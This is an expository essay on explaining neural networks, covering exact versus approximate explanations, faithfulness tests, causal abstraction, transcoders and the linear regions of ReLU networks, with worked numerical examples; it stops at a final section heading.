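# Exact and approximate explanations of neural networks, and what makes an explanation faithful

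## What an explanation of a neural network is, and when it is exact

An explanation of a neural network is a description, made for people, of what the network computes or how it arrives at its outputs. People need one because a training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good enough, and those numbers come without labels. Some explanations reproduce the network's computation in full, but most leave part of it out to be readable. How much the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for understanding a network, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

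### Weights, activations and layers

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input even though the weights are fixed after training. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

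A very small network might have two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

Its weights are all 1 or −1, and its biases are zero. On the input (3, 1) the activations are (2, 0) and the output is 2. On (1, 3) the activations are (0, 2) and the output is again 2. At least one of the two neurons is always zero, so the network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between its inputs.

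Large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and every later layer adds its result to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Attention blocks move information between tokens by adding to each token's stream a weighted mix of vectors computed from that token and earlier ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately and are small networks of the kind described above, often with a smoother function in place of ReLU.

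Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0). An attention block gives weight 0.75 to an earlier token that supplies (0, 4) and weight 0.25 to another that supplies (0, 8), so it adds (0, 5). The MLP block then receives (1, 5), computes the distance between the two coordinates, which is 4, and adds (4, 0). The stream now holds (5, 5), which a final matrix would convert into scores for the next token.

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that researchers take to stand for one recognisable property of the input. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for French text, the activation vector (3, 4) would contain that feature at strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Features often don't line up with neurons. Sharkey and colleagues review many studies in which single neurons responded to several unrelated kinds of input. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than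 it has neurons by having features share neurons. Three features fit into two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readout for each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When the first two are both active at strength 1, the readout for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This works only while few features are active at once, and each neuron's activation depends on more than one feature.

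### Four choices that fix an explanation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". We can still compare most explanations if we specify four things for each: the target (an output, an activation, or the weights), the inputs on which the explanation should hold, the language it uses, and the error allowed.

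Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, come close to this in mathematical form. They trained networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, using survey answers from 54 people, and then had a logic-programming system learn short lists of rules that imitate each network. Let f be the function the network computes, A a set of inputs, and 𝒯 the class of models that the chosen language allows, here rule lists. L(T, f, A) measures how badly a rule list T imitates f on A, and Ω(T) measures its complexity, for instance by the number of rules. T is an explanation of f on A if

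L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε, with T′ ranging over 𝒯, and Ω(T) ≤ κ.

The explanation is global if A covers all the inputs people intend to use the network on, and local if A is a small ball around one input. The definition measures the tolerance ε from the best model in the class, so the best rule list qualifies as an explanation even if it imitates the network poorly. Testing for exactness therefore requires an absolute bound, L(T, f, A) ≤ ε. An explanation is exact on A if this bound holds with ε = 0, and approximate if it holds only with a larger ε.

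The recipe study explains the network's output, while other explanations target its internals. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates explanations of processing (why this input leads to that output) from explanations of representation (what information the network contains). Extending the target from the output to internal values requires only a small formal change. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) points out that one can append the internal values to the output and explain the longer list.

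Whether an explanation is exact can depend on its target. If we add a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), to the small network and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the activations on the input (3, 1) become (2, 0, 3) and the output stays at 2. An explanation that includes only the first two neurons is still exact for the output on every input. But it explains the activations poorly, because it reconstructs them as (2, 0, 0) and misses the largest one.

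Whether an explanation is exact depends just as much on which inputs it covers. The explanation "the output is x₁ − x₂" is exact when x₁ ≥ x₂ and wrong everywhere else. On (1, 3), it gives −2, while the network gives 2. Every ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions like these, and a single formula gives the output within each region.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, distinguishes an explanation's expected error, which is averaged over some distribution of inputs, from its worst-case error over all inputs. If 99 inputs in every 100 are (3, 1) and the remaining one is (1, 3), then "the output is x₁ − x₂" has an expected error of 0.04 and a worst-case error of 4. Even an expected error of zero does not limit the error on inputs outside the distribution. Still, judging an explanation only as right or wrong would be too coarse for most purposes. *Tracking Equivalent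 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that all-or-nothing definitions make partial explanations hard to reason about, and uses distances between computations instead.

A formula or a rule list gives definite values that anyone can compare with the network's, but an English sentence often doesn't. Suzuki and Wang therefore call an explanation completely faithful only if a program fixed in advance can use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Without a condition like this, giving each network its own meaningless serial number would count as explaining it.

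An exact decomposition rewrites a network, or a stated part of it, as pieces that together reproduce the original computation exactly. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example. The usual formula for an attention layer stacks the results of its separate units, the attention heads, and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Splitting the matrix into blocks gives one term per head, and the terms add up to the same answer, just as the row (2, 3) times the column (4, 5) is the sum of two terms, 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. This decomposition covers only attention layers. The models that Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer have at most two layers and no MLP blocks, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP blocks. The decomposition is exact in both, but it leaves GPT-3's MLP blocks unexplained.

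### The weights and the one-sentence summary

An exact explanation of any network is always available, but it is very large. Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can give a "perfectly complete explanation" of a network by revealing all its mathematical operations and parameters. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Suzuki and Wang calculate how long it would take to read a language model's parameters. A small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the whole model once would take 14 years, not counting the time needed to understand it.

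At the other end is the one-sentence summary, such as "this model answers questions politely", which anybody can read but which is false on some inputs. Rao proves that any explanation sufficiently simpler than the network has such errors. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If the network computes f, and an explanation g has K(g) < K(f) − c for a constant c that does not depend on the network, then g and f disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than K(f) bits, which contradicts the definition of K(f).

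The theorem is certain, but it guarantees an error on only one input, which may never come up. It also compares the explanation's length with that of the shortest program for the function, not with the number of weights. The little network above can be described exactly and readably as "the distance between the two inputs", and so could a network with a billion weights that computed the same function. No general procedure can compute K(f), so nobody knows how much shorter than the weights an exact explanation of a large model could be.

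Suzuki and Wang try to close this gap by tying the length of an exact explanation to the difficulty of the task. Suppose a text e allows a fixed program to compute a model's probabilities Q(y|x) for every possible output y to an input x. One can then specify a particular y in two parts: the text e, and a code for y of about −log Q(y|x) bits, which is short if the model gives y a high probability. Together the two parts make a program that produces y from x. They cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y|x). Up to logarithmic terms and a constant,

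−log Q(y|x) + length of e ≥ C(y|x).

If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, e has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together, and that AI governance should start from the assumption that explanations are not completely faithful.

That conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. C(y|x) exceeds the length of y by at most a constant, so for one input the bound never requires an explanation much longer than the output, and a paragraph that explains a paragraph is readable. The bound is also low when outputs are merely unpredictable, as when a prompt has thousands of equally good answers, because −log Q(y|x) is then large as well. Suzuki and Wang openly state the rest as a hypothesis: no short program wrote good text before large language models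 did, and perhaps none ever will. Their theorem does not cover explanations with a small error, which they leave to future work.

### Completeness against interpretability in AlexNet

Most explanations used in practice lie between these extremes. Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand them, and on completeness. An explanation is more complete when it lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. They recommend evaluating a method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete, rather than at a single point.

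*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the completeness and interpretability of two ways of describing a layer's activations in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One describes each neuron separately, and the other uses principal components, which are directions through the space of activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance. It takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share, which is too many for a person to study one at a time.

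Variance is only a proxy for what the network uses, because a direction with little variance could still affect the output. Dey and colleagues therefore also removed directions one after another and measured the classifier's accuracy. In most layers, removing the top principal components lowered accuracy more than removing the top neurons. To test readability, they showed 22 people pairs of image strips, one ordered along a component or neuron and one shuffled, and asked which showed a coherent transition. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons. This is a modest test, because a person could identify the ordered strip without being able to predict what the network will do with a new photograph. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with directions found by dictionary learning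 (a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) and also concluded that neurons were the weaker basis.

In AlexNet, then, the neuron-by-neuron description was both less complete and less interpretable, so the choice of language can improve completeness and interpretability together. A trade-off between them remains. The full set of principal components is only a rotation of the neurons and reconstructs every activation exactly. Keeping only 42 components makes the description short enough to study but omits a fifth of the variance.

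### Which methods are exact

Lists of linear regions are exact on the regions they cover, and algebraic rewritings like the one for attention heads are exact for the part of the model they rewrite. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the replacement models built from them are approximate, because they reconstruct activations or layer outputs with some error. Probes, attribution scores and descriptions in words are also approximate, and usually describe something much narrower, such as one property of the activations or one output. Either kind of explanation can come with a certificate, which is a proved bound on the error of the explanation, or of the model itself, on a stated set or distribution of inputs.

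## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation that convinces every reader can still be wrong about the network. Behavioural fidelity is agreement between the explanation's outputs and the network's. An explanation can reproduce every output and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between the steps in the explanation and the steps the network takes to produce its output.

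### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe what can happen when people mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Such explanations are easy to produce, because a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce similar text whatever the model did.

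An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked better and so make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model.

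Most tests of faithfulness rest on one of three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This justifies judging an explanation by its behavioural fidelity.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay the same when the input barely changes.
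- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This justifies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

The assumption about predictions is false in general. A program can compute |x₁ − x₂| by adding two one-sided differences, as the small network in the previous section does, or by subtracting the smaller input from the larger.

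Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A simplified explanation nearly always fails on some input, so we learn little from another counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or neighbourhood of inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough when the model's task is judging the sentiment of film reviews, but not when it is answering questions.

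### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws a harsher conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a black box, people build a second, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the second model matched the black box completely, people could use it instead and would not need the black box.
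3. They do still need the black box, so the second model must differ from it on some inputs.
4. Nobody knows for certain whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones, so nobody can trust the explanations, or the black box that they describe.

Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole, Rudin would therefore use only models that people can read directly.

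Some explanations are exceptions to Rudin's argument. The formula x₁ − x₂ matches the small network exactly on only some inputs, so people still need the network for the rest. The description "the distance between the two inputs" makes the network unnecessary, as Rudin's second premise implies, but the network was opaque until somebody found that description. Rudin is right about networks whose functions have no short description, and Rao's theorem about simpler explanations proves a version of the claim.

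It is more doubtful that an explanation is untrustworthy because it is wrong somewhere. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour around one decision. Fleisher grants that the linear model computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives a different output, but argues that it can still give significant understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in a model. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but the law still explains how gases behave under many conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives the same answer to a dilemma similar to Rudin's, in which a fully accurate explanation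 is as opaque as the model and a simplified one contains some falsehood.

This reply leaves open which falsehoods are harmless. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that a Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the simplification. With the gas law, physicists can add the interactions back term by term and confirm that they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Under the theory of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a distortion is acceptable only if it does not affect the factors that make a difference to the result. Sullivan finds that methods which score the importance of input features often fail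 this test, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision.

An explanation can be false and still useful, but whoever offers it has to show that what it omits doesn't matter for the question at hand. Even then, it may give only limited understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that such explanations can help people grasp a model in general terms, but not understand why it computes what it does.

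### Why matching outputs is not enough

Rudin describes an explanation that imitated a model well but may have named the wrong cause. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history, and matching outputs don't show which of these COMPAS uses. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

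High fidelity can also miss whatever makes a network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained networks to predict numerical quantities and then fitted a linear model, the surrogate, to each network's predictions. If f is the network and g the surrogate, the linearity score is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

The score equals 1 when the surrogate matches the network perfectly and about 0 when the surrogate does no better than a constant guess. Eshbaugh also fitted an ordinary linear model directly to the data as a baseline and scored all three models against the true values with R², which works the same way.

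As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x) with some noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while λ was −0.01, as it should be for a function that no straight line fits. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely, with λ = 0.92. But against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67, so the baseline, which doesn't use the network, gave a better linear account of the costs than the surrogate did.

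That gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, these figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. The fitting procedure or the choice of test data probably explains part of the gap.

In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the network learned from districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched it about equally well there and in the richest tenth, with a fidelity score (λ) near 0.65 in both. The score did not reflect a reversal in which model was more accurate. In the middle range the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.199 higher, but in the richest tenth the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's was 0.086 lower. Eshbaugh compares surrogates with the data and not with the network's internal steps, so these results concern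 the limits of fidelity scores and do not directly test whether a surrogate captures the network's mechanism.

### The absolute-value model

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case in which the true mechanism is known. The model replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

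Olah trained a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, to imitate this model. Each number in the training inputs was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoder found the two-neuron solution almost exactly. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

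p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ is a scaling factor, unrelated to Eshbaugh's score. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On input p, the product p·x is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature outputs p, which is correct. On (1, 0, 0, …), the ReLU gives 0 and the feature stays off. In effect, the transcoder has memorised p. The model has no such feature and handles p like any other input.

The extra feature appears because training also rewards the transcoder for using few features at a time. Handling p one number at a time takes three active features, while the memorising feature handles it alone. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the pressure towards sparsity, and found that their product determined whether memorising features formed.

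At p the outputs of model and transcoder agree, but they respond differently to a small change. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the model's first output rises by 0.1 and its other outputs stay the same. In the transcoder p·x rises to 3.1, and the memorising feature raises all three outputs by 0.1. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of these sensitivities, with one row per output and one column per input. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are

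| Model | Memorising feature |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 in the example. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, so Olah compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a nudge in a random direction. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

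Olah acknowledges weaknesses in this remedy. Training can reduce the penalty without improving the mechanism, by creating features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they barely reduce sparsity, but they change the Jacobian a great deal. A perfect match may not even be desirable, because a readable stand-in need not reproduce the side effects of features sharing neurons. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian should contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones caused by this sharing.

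We cannot learn from a toy model how often trained transcoders go wrong in this way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the originals less well than those of the selected neurons, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction. But a transcoder outperformed a sparse autoencoder in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an experiment on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder.

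### Interventions and causal abstraction

A more demanding test of a claimed mechanism is to change a value inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Two explanations of the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂| both give the right output on every input. In the first, the neuron h₁ holds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, h₂ holds the amount by which x₂ exceeds x₁, and the network adds them. In the second, h₁ stands for the larger input, h₂ stands for the smaller, and the network subtracts the smaller from the larger.

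We can test these explanations by running the network on (1, 3), where the activations are (0, 2), and overwriting h₁ with 5, its value on the input (7, 2). The output becomes 5 + 2 = 7, as the adding explanation predicts. The subtracting explanation predicts 6, because the larger input would change from 3 to 7 while the smaller stayed at 1, so the intervention rules it out.

Causal abstraction uses this kind of test as a definition. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment map φ translates a layer's activations h into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, replace the coordinates for one variable with those from another input, translate back with φ⁻¹ and finish the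 network's computation. They also make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if all such replacements have matching effects in both. In practice, researchers test a sample of replacements and report how often the outputs agree, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The usual search method learns φ from data and restricts it to linear maps that preserve distances. This assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions. Causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear, and some researchers have found cases where networks store information non-linearly.

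### When a perfect fit is empty

Sutter and colleagues prove that causal abstraction loses its meaning if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every output is reachable from some activation of every layer;
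- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, activations that identify the input contain everything needed to compute any variable of any algorithm. The map can do that computation itself, and when it converts the variables back into activations, it can produce whatever activations lead the network to the required output.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task they are tested on. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to fill in "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models of 31 to 410 million parameters follow an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learn the task. But with a sufficiently complex non-linear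 map, the algorithm fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy even when their weights were random. A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm for the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

Linear maps distinguished better between trained and less-trained models. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

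Testing a map on new data reveals some of the fits that don't explain the network. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map with one set of names and tested it with another, the accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how complex the map was and how much the test inputs differed from those used to fit it.

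### Several explanations of one network

Even with simple maps, more than one explanation can pass a test of faithfulness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

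They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. There were about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry their intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

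When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. It's hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks.

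The circuit counts probably overstate the problem, because a circuit can compute XOR on its own even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. The 159 placements are stronger evidence of it, because they passed interventions on the intact network. Méloux and colleagues also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying entities but give identical predictions. But physicists can prove that equivalence, whereas two explanations of a network may agree on every input tested so far but differ on a new one. Olah's memorising feature is an example, because you can't tell from the transcoder's output on p how it will respond to a slightly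 different input.

### Stricter definitions and better inferences

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal computation already explains its output, which gives other explanations something definite to match. They therefore define an explanation E as explanatorily faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that the activations sᵢ that E gives at each layer i closely match M's activations xᵢ on data from D. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a closer match than rough monitoring does.

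This definition rules out an explanation that gets only the final output right. It also makes it harder to hide an algorithm inside an alignment map, as long as the map counts as part of the explanation. But it compares activations layer by layer, so it cannot detect a wrong mechanism inside a single layer. For example, Olah's transcoder, with its memorising feature, gives nearly the right layer output on the training data, so it would count as highly faithful over that distribution.

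For choosing between explanations that fit equally well, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. The problem is a practical one: two research teams studying the same algorithmic task published explanations of the same model that contradict each other. One criterion is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had seen when it was proposed. Another is that an explanation should be hard to vary. If Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the known data and k(E) is its complexity, E should be at a local maximum of

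log Acc(E) − k(E),

so that no small edit improves the balance of fit and complexity. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues do badly here, since they are complex and failed on new names. For the XOR network the criteria help less, because many of its explanations are about equally simple and fit perfectly.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should be precise about which claim their evidence supports. If researchers can read information from a network's activations, the network represents that information but may not use it. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and it can also exaggerate the component's contribution. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region stops the bird singing at once, while permanent damage causes only temporary problems. The sudden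 silencing has a larger effect because it also disturbs circuits further along. In language models, an intervention can understate a component's contribution, because later components partly compensate for a removed attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to establish a component's role state in advance which internal quantities an intervention should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

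Their principles include no numerical threshold for calling an explanation faithful. To deal with non-uniqueness, they suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Other researchers have found that a circuit's overall algorithm can remain fairly stable while the components that carry it out change. In the small network, swapping the two neurons changes which neuron holds each one-sided difference, but the network still adds the two differences.

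## Exact explanation by linear regions

The small network from the earlier sections has two linear regions, and other ReLU networks may have a great many. Within each region, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, called an affine map. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this map without training a second model and checking how well it imitates the network.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

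The activation pattern of an input records which ReLU neurons are on, meaning that their output is positive, and which are off. Once we know the pattern, ReLU becomes ordinary multiplication, by 1 for a neuron that is on and by 0 for a neuron that is off. For a whole layer, this means multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, which has the pattern's ones and zeros along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A network with two hidden layers, weight matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃ then computes

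f(x) = A₃D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁)x + (A₃D₂A₂D₁b₁ + A₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is a single matrix and the second is a constant. Deeper networks only make the products longer.

This formula holds for every input with the same pattern. A neuron is on when its weighted sum is above zero and off otherwise. With the pattern fixed, each sum is an affine function of the input, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. Together, the inequalities define a convex region with flat sides.

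Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y), h₃ = ReLU(−y)

k₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − h₃), k₂ = ReLU(h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₃)

output = k₁ − k₂ + k₃

In the pattern 110110, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off, so D₁ and D₂ both have 1, 1, 0 on the diagonal. The sums in the first layer are x, y and −y, so the pattern requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0, and the layer passes on (x, y, 0). The sums in the second layer are −x + y, y and 0, so the pattern also requires −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0, and the layer passes on (−x + y, y, 0). The output is therefore (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x.

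The six inequalities reduce to two, x > 0 and y > x. For example, on the input (1, 3), the first layer gives (1, 3, 0), the second gives (2, 3, 0), and the output is 2 − 3 = −1, which matches the formula.

The formula −x has perfect behavioural fidelity in this region, but it leaves out an intermediate step. The network computes y − x and then subtracts y, and multiplying the matrices together cancels the y terms. An explanation that shows this step has to keep the matrices separate.

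Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that the matrix for a region is also the network's Jacobian there, the table of sensitivities that Olah used to compare a transcoder with the original layer. Standard software for computing derivatives can therefore produce the formula for any input.

### Six ways to count the regions

Six neurons could have 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this network. For instance, no input turns on both h₂ and h₃, because y would have to be both positive and negative.

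| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |

The count of seven linear regions depends on how a linear region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, which give this network between three and seven regions.

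| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | one piece of the smallest division into convex pieces, each with a single formula | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest possible connected open set with a single formula | 3 |
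| Closed connected region | a largest possible connected closed set with a single formula and full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | all inputs that share a formula, connected or not, if they have full dimension | 3 |

Two of the seven activation regions are half-lines with no area, which leaves five with area. In three of those five, the output is −y. Together these three span 225 degrees around the origin, which is too wide for a single convex piece, so the smallest division into convex pieces has four in all. If pieces don't have to be convex, the three regions merge into one.

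The last three definitions agree here but not in general. Stargalla and colleagues give another function with nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. The closed count can be lower than the open one because a line through a third area can join two separate areas that share a formula, if the third area's formula agrees with theirs along that line.

These differences have caused errors in published work. For example, Wang designed an algorithm to list closed connected regions by merging activation regions that touch and share a formula. But a closed connected region is not always a union of whole activation regions, so the algorithm does not produce the intended set.

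The first two definitions depend on the neurons and the other four depend only on the function, which is the difference that matters for explanation. In the first section we added an idle neuron, ReLU(x₁) with an outgoing weight of zero, to the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|. This neuron raises the number of proper activation regions from two to four but leaves the number of affine regions at two, so the boundary it adds matters only for explaining the activations.

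### Finding the regions

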